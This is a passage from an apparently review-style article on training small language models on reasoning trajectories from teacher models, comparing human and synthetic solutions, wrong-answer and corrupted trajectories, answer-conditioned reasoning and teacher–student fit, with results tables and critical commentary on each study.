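Adding the outward signs of reasoning therefore wasn't enough. Du and colleagues also found that deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ trajectories did little harm, with the student still scoring 18.7%. Training on 50 QwQ trajectories with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, slightly more than training on correct ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the trajectories matters, and suggest that the mixture of authors made the human text harder to learn from. They didn't test the effect of mixed authorship, for example by having one person write all 50 solutions.

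The 14-point gap is hard to explain by world knowledge that only QwQ supplied. The human and synthetic solutions answered the same 50 problems, so they needed many of the same theorems and formulas. QwQ's abandoned attempts may have mentioned extra facts, but 20 trajectories produced most of the gain, and that few can't cover much of competition mathematics.

### How far does the result reach?

Du and colleagues varied the difficulty, variety and length of their QwQ trajectories, and every set of 50 gave a pass@1 between 18.7% and 23.3%. The gap between human and synthetic text is much larger than that spread. But the gap comes from one student and one teacher, both in the same model family, and one set of 50 problems.

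A more serious weakness is that Du and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, using only the 50 QwQ trajectories. The student trained on those trajectories scored 19.3% at the chosen rate, but only 6.5% at a rate ten times higher and 8.5% at a rate ten times lower, not far above the results for human text. They didn't run a separate search for the human solutions, so some of those solutions' disadvantage may come from settings that didn't suit them.

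Smaller students also failed to benefit in the same way. After training on the same QwQ trajectories, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the 72-billion-parameter comparison model, and Qwen2.5-14B did only slightly better. A 7-billion-parameter student could improve a good deal and still fall short of that model, but the results do suggest that a few dozen examples work only when the student already has most of the necessary ability.

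### Correct human solutions and wrong synthetic ones

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used smaller student models and much more data. The main teacher, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, made 64 attempts at each training problem. The researchers put trajectories with correct final answers in one dataset and those with wrong final answers in another, then compared both with the human solutions.

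MATH had 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 correct trajectories and 6,076 wrong ones. GSM8K had only 594 examples of each kind, because the teacher seldom got those problems wrong, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, had 354. The table gives the best test accuracy during each training run.

| Test | Student | Human | Synthetic, correct answer | Synthetic, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
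| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |

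For the Gemma and Llama students, training on synthetic text worked better than training on human text in every comparison, even when all the final answers in the synthetic text were wrong. These students learned little from the human solutions. On MATH, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the Llama student did no better after training on them than with four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems before training, was an exception. It did better on MATH after training on human solutions than on Gemma's.

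A trajectory can be mostly sound even if its final answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer trajectories from Gemma and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with correct answers, four had seriously flawed reasoning. In one of these, the teacher was counting the ways to choose four courses, and it reached the correct total of nine by luck after counting the same three combinations three times and missing the others. An answer check would keep that trajectory but discard one with sound reasoning and a slip at the end.

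Correct answers still mattered in Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must combine given numbers to reach a target. The three students scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct trajectories, and between 16% and 21% after training on wrong ones. There were no human solutions to compare.

### How many flawed solutions can a student tolerate?

To find out when errors begin to hurt training, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write deliberately bad solutions with invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. Chandra and colleagues mixed such solutions with trajectories that reached correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

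| Training data | MATH accuracy | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Synthetic, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The student did about as well with a quarter of its data flawed as it did with human solutions. It scored 8% when all the solutions were flawed, below the 12% it scored without any training. Ordinary wrong-answer trajectories were much less harmful than invented mathematics, presumably because many of their steps are right. The next section covers experiments with other kinds of error.

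### Closeness to the student's own text

Chandra and colleagues explain the advantage of synthetic text partly by its closeness to what the student would write itself. Their evidence is the loss at the start of training, in the last column of the table. If L is the average loss per token, the typical probability that the student gives each token is

$$\bar p = e^{-L}$$

That comes to about 0.42 for the human solutions and 0.57 for the synthetic ones with correct answers, so before any training, the human text is harder for the student to predict. Since unlikely tokens produce the largest updates, more of the training on human text may go toward learning unfamiliar wording.

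To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter student. The larger student did better with the paraphrases than with any other dataset. Paraphrased programs raised MBPP scores by 5 to 18 points. The paraphrases were meant to keep the content of the originals, so new facts are unlikely to have caused these gains.

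In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had reached a similar view with different teachers and students. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 algebra problems from MATH. Its accuracy was 18.5% before training, 20.6% after training on human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. The extra detail in GPT-4's solutions didn't explain the difference. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions step by step, they became longer than GPT-4's own, but training on them raised accuracy to only 22.3%.

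Ren and colleagues also found that human explanations raised Mistral's accuracy on ECQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 50.4% to 68.0%. GPT-4's explanations gave 72.2%, but GPT-4 had seen the correct answers before writing its explanations.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because text that the student predicts easily can still teach it nonsense. The deliberately flawed solutions had almost the same starting loss as the good ones, yet accuracy ranged from 8% to 23%. In the paraphrasing test, the base model's perplexity ($e^L$) fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. This lowers the loss by about 0.03, a tenth of the difference between human and synthetic text in the table. Either a very small change in closeness has a large effect, or the paraphrases helped for some other reason, such as a more consistent layout.

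Added notation may also raise the loss on human text. Cobbe and colleagues used a program and a model to add calculator marks to GSM8K's solutions, such as "<<4*2=8>>" in the middle of a sentence. Chandra and colleagues' prompts include GSM8K examples with these marks. If their training data kept the marks too, part of the apparent difference between human and synthetic writing on GSM8K comes from these software-generated additions.

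Taking the best test score from each run makes some differences look more secure than they are. On MATH, Llama's best score is 23% when trained on wrong-answer trajectories and 19% when trained on human solutions, but the averages over the whole run are 15% and 17%. On GSM8K the advantage of wrong-answer trajectories is much firmer, with averages of 49% and 25%. Chandra and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment five times with Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong trajectories and 22.3% with correct ones. The repetitions address chance variation in training, but all used the same 500 test questions, and the 2-point gap between human solutions and wrong trajectories is about ten questions.

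There is therefore good evidence that small students with low starting scores learn more from correct synthetic trajectories than from human solutions. The claim that wrong trajectories also beat human solutions is well supported on GSM8K but weaker on MATH. Closeness plausibly explains part of these results, and it would also apply to mismatches between model teachers and their students, discussed in a later section.

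### Where people are still needed

Du and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues both used questions from human sources, and the answer filters relied on reference answers. But people are needed less for writing training questions than they used to be. In 2021, GSM8K's writers could already start from questions generated by GPT-3. Guha and colleagues found that model-written questions taught student models about as well as human-written ones.

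Checking has also changed. For *GSM-Plus* (2024), a set of altered GSM8K problems, annotators who had passed a qualifying exam revised 18.85% of the variations that GPT-4 produced. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues used only newer models to check CHIMERA. Vendrow and colleagues and *KisMATH* used models to pick out suspicious questions and people to decide what was wrong with them. This saves most of the labour and can also catch human mistakes. In another re-checked benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues found a question where a human expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

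People are most useful for writing new test questions, because a teacher model may have seen the old ones. GSM1k's annotators wrote problems to match those in GSM8K, so that researchers could test whether models did equally well on unpublished questions. Other annotators could barely tell the two sets apart. When asked to pick the one GSM1k problem from a group with four GSM8K problems, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

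## What errors in a teacher's trajectories do to the student

Teacher models make mistakes, and nobody reads hundreds of thousands of trajectories to find them before training. How much a mistake harms the student's performance depends heavily on its type. A wrong number in an otherwise orderly solution does surprisingly little harm, but a solution that states the right answer before working it out can do a lot.

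### Four kinds of noise

The calcium carbonate question, whose answer is 4.4 g, can go wrong in several ways.

| Kind of noise | Example | Does an answer check remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | The teacher takes the molar mass of CO₂ as 46 g/mol and ends with 4.6 g. | Yes |
| Right answer from wrong steps | The teacher takes the molar mass of CaCO₃ as 50 g/mol, gets 0.2 mol, then wrongly assumes that two moles release only one mole of CO₂. The errors cancel and leave 4.4 g. | No |
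| Abandoned attempt | The teacher starts calculating the volume of the gas, notices that the question asks for its mass, and starts again. | No |
| Reasoning backwards from a known answer | The teacher opens with "the answer should be 4.4 g" and then looks for a calculation that gives it. | No |

Three of these trajectories end in 4.4 g, and an answer check tests only that final value. Reasoning backwards is a particular risk with answer-conditioned trajectories, such as those *STaR* used for questions the model had got wrong. A teacher with the answer in its prompt will nearly always finish with that answer, so the check filters out almost none of these trajectories.

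"Noise" is an imprecise term for abandoned attempts, which may contain no false statements. They can be useful because they give the student examples of detecting a mistake and recovering from it.

### Students trained only on wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong final answers by training students only on trajectories that ended in one. Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, wrote 16 trajectories for each of 3,000 mathematics questions. Of the 48,000 trajectories, 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of four students on each set. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

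| Student | Before training | Correct trajectories | Incorrect trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

If A is accuracy, the share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{A_{\text{incorrect}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

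It came to 94.7% over these runs and a second set with a different loss function. Llama kept the smallest share of its gain, about 79% in the runs shown here.

The result held for more than one teacher. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct trajectories and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. With much longer trajectories from Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%. Correct and incorrect trajectories also gave similar results when the training questions were about science instead of mathematics.

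Yu and colleagues then tested students on their training questions. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of them correctly before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong answers. If it had mainly memorised those answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

One of their examples suggests why. The task is to multiply a long row of fractions, 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 502. In the incorrect trajectory, the teacher starts and ends the row one term too late, but it spots the cancellation, writes out the product and correctly calculates that the wrong row equals 503/2. A student can still learn the method from this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect trajectories are nearly right in this way, as Chandra and colleagues also found, and that they did not test different types of error separately.

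The two sets also differ in difficulty. A question that the teacher solves in 14 of its 16 attempts adds 14 trajectories to the correct set and 2 to the incorrect one, while a question it never solves appears only in the incorrect set. The incorrect set is therefore weighted towards harder questions, and it is also 16% larger. If students learn more from harder questions, this could hide part of the harm done by the errors. A cleaner comparison would pair one correct and one incorrect trajectory for each question that the teacher sometimes solves. The hidden harm may be small, though, because in another of their experiments, covered in a later section, students learned about as much from easy questions as from a random selection.

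A question's difficulty may also affect how much harm an error does. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained students on either correct trajectories alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, separately for easy and hard questions. Adding the incorrect trajectories lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 45.0% to 40.2% with easy questions, but raised it from 45.6% to 47.3% with hard ones. Since 88% of their own data was hard, they kept the incorrect trajectories in their final dataset of 1.5 million samples.

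The evidence that training on wrong answers to hard questions helps the student is weak. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a gain of 1.7 points is half a question. The loss from wrong answers to easy questions is larger, but it was under one point on AIME 2025 and a programming benchmark. Su and colleagues suggest that wrong examples help a model tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with supervised fine-tuning, where nothing marks an example as wrong and the student learns to imitate all of them. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer to an easy question usually involves a basic error, while a wrong answer to a hard one may come from a single slip in a long, mostly valid solution.

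### Answers that don't match the steps

In those experiments, the wrong answers came from the teacher's own mistakes. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, instead attached wrong answers to sound reasoning. They had GPT-4o, which has no special training in long reasoning, write trajectories in the style of DeepSeek-R1. They prompted it to frame the problem, explore, verify and combine its findings, and to use phrases such as "wait" and "what if" when it changed direction. They kept 18,242 trajectories with correct answers. For a second dataset, they had a smaller model replace each final answer with a wrong one in the same format, such as 9.11 in place of 9.9. The table gives the students' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

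| Student | Before training | GPT-4o trajectories | The same with wrong answers | Answers only, no trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 64.2% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |

R1's own trajectories did somewhat better than GPT-4o's imitations, at 68.4%, 78.2% and 89.0%. Lippmann and Yang conclude that much of the benefit comes from the style of the text. But GPT-4o's trajectories also contained real reasoning that led to correct answers, and Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that style alone is not enough.

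Students trained on the wrong answers kept only 41% to 52% of the gain, far less than in Yu and colleagues' experiment, even though the reasoning was correct up to the answer. This is probably because the replaced answers contradict the working, whereas 503/2 in the fractions example is wrong but follows from the steps above it. A student that repeatedly reads a sound derivation of 9.9 followed by "9.11" learns that its final answer need not follow from its reasoning. The two experiments used different teachers and students, so this comparison is only suggestive.

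Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026), paired incorrect steps with correct answers. They used rules to break questions into smaller steps, which let them generate trajectories that were verifiably correct or incorrect. Every training example ended in the correct answer. Training on incorrect steps did not necessarily lower the students' accuracy. They also checked each step the students wrote at test time and found that correct trajectories led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems.

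These were question-answering tasks, where a model can sometimes answer from memory, so the steps may matter less than in mathematics. Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trajectory. Students trained on R1's long trajectories were the most accurate, but the raters found those trajectories the hardest to follow.

### Corrupted numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of damage most directly in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with 4,618 correct trajectories from QwQ-32B-Preview and made many damaged versions. In some, they changed the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits at random. In others, they deleted whole steps, shuffled them or swapped in steps from other solutions, without editing the text within any step. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and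 averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% |
| Original trajectories | 66.3% |
| Trajectories with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% |
| All phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
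| 100% of steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| 100% of steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

(Their table prints 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%, which is also the figure in their text.)

The student could learn from text full of statements like "1 + 1 = 3", but it gained little from correct steps in random order. After training on fully shuffled trajectories, it opened more than 92% of its responses with a word like "wait" or "alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred back to cases and calculations that did not exist. A student trained on steps taken from other solutions would announce "Case 2" without a Case 1.

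Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The collapse to 2.7% shows that this is too strong. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the sudden drop. If a fraction c of the digits is replaced at random, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{10}$$

At c = 0.7, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the nine wrong digits, so it remains the best guess. At c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely and the text no longer contains any arithmetic to learn. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a mistake that the teacher keeps repeating does not. This experiment did not test repeated mistakes.

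The contrast also depends on how much of the trajectory is altered. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, about as much as randomising 70% of the digits, and there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two changes. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 62% and 56% or less is harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell steadily as more steps were shuffled, deleted or replaced.

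Li and colleagues also trained the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The student did about as well as with full training, even though fewer than 5% as many weights were trained. Since earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, they take this as a sign that the student mostly learned patterns. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison does not measure what the student knew before or after training.

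### Abandoned attempts

Dead ends in a teacher's trajectory could be either useful practice for the student or clutter. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, call the steps on an abandoned route "failed steps". A judge model draws each trajectory as a graph and marks the failed steps. The failed-step fraction is their share of all steps, so a trajectory with 6 failed steps out of 40 has a fraction of 0.15.

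In one experiment, three student models trained on mathematics trajectories from DeepSeek-R1, using either 10,000 with failed steps or 10,000 without. The students trained without failed steps generally scored higher, in mathematics and on a school science test, and wrote shorter answers. Trajectories with failed steps probably come from harder questions on average, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

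A second comparison shows the size of the effect better. Luo and colleagues started with 30,000 training trajectories, 8,819 of which contained failed steps. They dropped those 8,819, replaced them with trajectories without failed steps, or rewrote them with a model trained for the purpose. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the general tests cover science and other subjects outside mathematics.

| Training data | Examples | Mathematics | General tests |
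|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Original trajectories | 30,000 | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Failed-step trajectories dropped | 21,181 | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| Failed-step trajectories replaced | 30,000 | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| Failed-step trajectories rewritten | 30,000 | 54.2% | 71.1% |

Replacing the trajectories raised the mathematics score by only 0.9 points. Scores from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.64 points across three random seeds, so a single gain of 0.9 could be chance. Dropping the trajectories lowered the score by about as much, presumably because less training data remained. Failed steps therefore seem to do only a little harm.

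Rewriting worked much better and also prevented the large fall on the general tests. The rewriting model received a reward only if no failed steps remained, and a larger one if the student could easily predict the new text. Removing either part of the reward lowered mathematics scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points, so the gain does not come only from removing failed steps.

This is compatible with two studies in which editing trajectories hurt the student, because the edits were different. Li and colleagues' student got worse when they deleted steps, and Griot and colleagues' students lost accuracy when they trained on shortened trajectories. Deleting arbitrary steps leaves gaps in the argument, whereas Luo and colleagues instructed their rewriter to remove dead ends, keep the essential checks and fill in any missing links. When they instead sent it a random selection of trajectories, many of which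 had no dead ends, Qwen2.5-7B scored at most 51.4% in mathematics, slightly less than with no rewriting. Like Griot and colleagues' result, this suggests that rewriting a sound trajectory tends to make it worse.

### Reasoning backwards from the answer

Trajectories with no wrong answers have produced far more damaging results. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two trajectories for each of 935 mathematics problems. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. All 1,870 trajectories ended in the correct answer. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on each set.

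| Test | Teacher did not see the answer | Teacher saw the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before training, the student scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so the answer-conditioned trajectories damaged an ability it already had. Its score did not fall on the easiest problems but fell by about 20 points on the two hardest levels. Length does not explain the difference. The answer-conditioned trajectories were shorter on average, but when Lee and colleagues shortened the other trajectories to match, the student still scored 95.0%.

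The same thing happened when the teacher and student came from different model families. Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% on MATH-500 after training on trajectories from an NVIDIA Nemotron model that had not seen the answers, and 79.2% when the teacher had seen them, a difference of 14.8 points. With a teacher from the GLM family, the difference was 10.2 points. Eight models that trained on their own trajectories all did worse, by 1.2 to 29.8 points, when they had seen the answers while generating them. Programming scores fell by 9 to 10 points, although every program in the training data passed its tests. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science did not fall.

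The problem was mostly the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the prompt still contained the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. Using the answer only for a final check gave 93.7%. Teachers that reasoned towards the answer tended to state it early. In 47% of the answer-conditioned trajectories, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. (Even a teacher that has not seen the answer sometimes reaches it early and spends the rest of the text checking it.)

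To test whether stating the answer early caused the damage, Lee and colleagues trained a student only on the 438 answer-conditioned trajectories that did so. It scored 64.2%, compared with 94.0% for a student trained on the same problems without the answer in the prompt. They then deleted only the line that first stated the answer from each trajectory, typically 1.4% of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap.

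That figure may be a little high, because 64.2% was the lowest result of three training runs. The best run reached 71.8%, and measured from that result, deleting the line would still recover about 77% of the gap.

The students' behaviour fits this explanation. The student trained on answer-conditioned trajectories also stated answers early in its own solutions, even though it had no answer to copy. It then wrote longer responses and ran out of space more often than the other student, failing to give a usable answer to 7.4% of the problems compared with 0.4%. Du and colleagues had warned of the same risk in human solutions.

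Answer-conditioned trajectories can still help a weaker student. One of the eight models, a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 79.6% to 82.4% with them, but it reached 89.7% with trajectories written without the answer. This may explain why the technique helped in *STaR*, since GPT-J had far more room to improve than a model that already scores 95%.

A teacher can also learn to use the answer well. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher that always sees the question and its full solution and has to write the explanation that connects them. They score each explanation with a student model:

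$$R = r_{\text{understanding}} - \lambda \, r_{\text{surprise}}$$

The first term is higher when the student, given the explanation, assigns the correct solution a high probability. On its own, this would reward a teacher for repeating the solution. The second term prevents that by measuring how far the teacher's predictions for each token, made with access to the solution, differ from those of a student given only the question and the explanation so far. It includes the worst single token as well as the average, so one unjustified leap lowers the score substantially even in a long explanation. λ sets the weight of this penalty. An opening line like "the answer should be 4.4 g" would score badly, because a student given only the question has no basis for predicting it.

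Cetin and colleagues compared this teacher with a pipeline that collects and cleans up trajectories from DeepSeek-R1, a model about a hundred times larger. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with the small teacher's explanations, and 46.6% with R1's trajectories. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. These margins are modest, and the two methods differ in teacher, prompt and reward, but the results show that trajectories from a teacher that sees the solution can be at least as useful as R1's.

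### Why a slip does less harm than a broken derivation

Most of these findings make sense if a student mainly learns how each step follows from the ones before it. After a slip, the teacher usually reasons correctly from the wrong value, so nearly all the later tokens still show valid steps. When a trajectory opens with the answer, nothing before it supports that answer, and the student can only learn to guess. Shuffling causes the same problem throughout, because steps depend on results that have not yet appeared. A swapped answer makes only the last step invalid, which would explain why it did more harm than a slip by the teacher but still improved the students.

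Most of the steps in a trajectory have to be valid as well as in good order. Chandra and colleagues' invented formulas appeared in tidy, step-by-step solutions, and training only on these left the student worse than no training at all. Abandoned attempts did little harm, which fits the pattern reasonably well, because the argument stays connected when the text marks a route as abandoned before starting again.

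This explanation combines results from separate experiments, and researchers have tested only parts of it. Li and colleagues varied both numbers and order in the same trajectories, but with one teacher, one student and only mathematics. Lee and colleagues' deletion of a single line is the cleanest causal test, but it covers one kind of disorder in 438 trajectories. The students also started at very different levels. Yu and colleagues' students began with average scores between 7% and 20%, so almost any orderly mathematics might have helped them, while Qwen3-8B began at 95% on MATH-500 and had little to gain. Training a model as strong as Qwen3-8B on ordinary wrong-answer trajectories would show whether slips are harmless or whether weak students benefit despite them.

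Nearly all of these experiments also measure success by final answers in mathematics or programming. A false fact, such as a wrong decomposition temperature for calcium carbonate, is a local error too. A student could learn to reason well from the rest of the trajectory and still learn the wrong temperature, and a mathematics score would not show this.

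## Why the strongest teacher is not always the best one

An error-free trajectory can still be of little use to a particular student. Suppose a teacher answers the calcium carbonate question with "that is 0.1 mol, so 4.4 g". A student that can't convert grams to moles won't learn how from this, because the teacher skipped the step. If the teacher includes the step in wording to which the student assigns very low probability, much of the training goes into learning the wording, as may happen with human solutions. If the teacher checks the result six times, a small student may learn to keep checking without learning when to stop. These effects depend on the student as well as the teacher, so a teacher's test score is a poor guide to how well its students will do.

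### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems from MATH. One comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size. Another used solutions from two chat models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

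| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
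| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long solutions. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence that small students also need small teachers is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and two of the five benchmarks are very small.

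Li and colleagues suggest that small models know too little about the subject to follow a strong teacher, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model the same size as one of the general students, had a much smaller gap between training on long and short solutions. The amount of data probably matters too, since DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned well from long trajectories when it had 800,000 samples. Mixing the two kinds of solution also helped. Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.9% with one long solution for every four short ones, more than with either kind alone.

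### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, made a much broader comparison. They had eleven reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models separately on each teacher's solutions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers and three of the students.

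| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 77.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120B | 88.3% | 15.2% | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7% | 14.5% | 35.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

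Two of these students scored about as high with the 4-billion-parameter teacher as with DeepSeek-R1, and the third scored higher. Yang and colleagues measured how well properties of a teacher predicted the order of the students' scores, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The average correlation was 0.01 for the teacher's size and 0.23 for the teacher's own score.

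They propose a measure that depends on the student. It combines each token's surprisal, −log p, which is also that token's contribution to the training loss, with its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. The most probable token has rank 1. For a trajectory x with tokens t_k, the rank-surprisal ratio is

$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{Rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

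A lower ratio is better because it indicates tokens that the student probably would not have chosen, and can therefore learn from, but that were among its top alternatives. The cap of 100 keeps a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum.

Take the three tokens from the calcium carbonate trajectory in the first section, with their earlier probabilities and some invented ranks.

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal |
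|---|---|---|---|
| "44" | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 |
| "4.4" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 |
| "Let" | 0.02 | 6 | 3.91 |
| Sum | | 11 | 7.01 |

The ratio is 11 / 7.01, or about 1.6. If the student already gave all three tokens a probability of 0.90, the ranks would add up to 3 and the surprisals to 0.32, for a ratio of 9.5. The student would learn almost nothing from the trajectory. If the teacher instead opened its check with an odd word in place of "Let", one with probability 0.0002 and rank 400, the capped ranks would add up to 105 and the surprisals to 11.6. The ratio would be 9.0, which is nearly as bad.

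The ratio's correlation with students' scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.65 for the best of the other measures. Training Qwen3-14B on the trajectory with the lowest ratio among 33 candidates for each problem gave a score of 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for random picks and 77.4% for the best single teacher. However, the 0.86 correlation is based on only eleven datasets per student, and it falls to 0.70 if the cap is 50 instead of 100.

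The ratio, like the training loss, does not distinguish facts from reasoning, so using it to select trajectories could favour those with plausible facts that the student has not yet learned. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with mathematics, where this effect would be hard to notice.

### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b

gpt-oss-120b was one of the worst teachers in that study, but Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found it better than DeepSeek-R1. They used about 500,000 mathematics problems, a hundred times as many, and kept only trajectories with correct answers. Both teachers solved the same problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gpt-oss trajectories gave better results by about 5 points for three Qwen students and by 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 50.5% with them and 29.5% with R1's.

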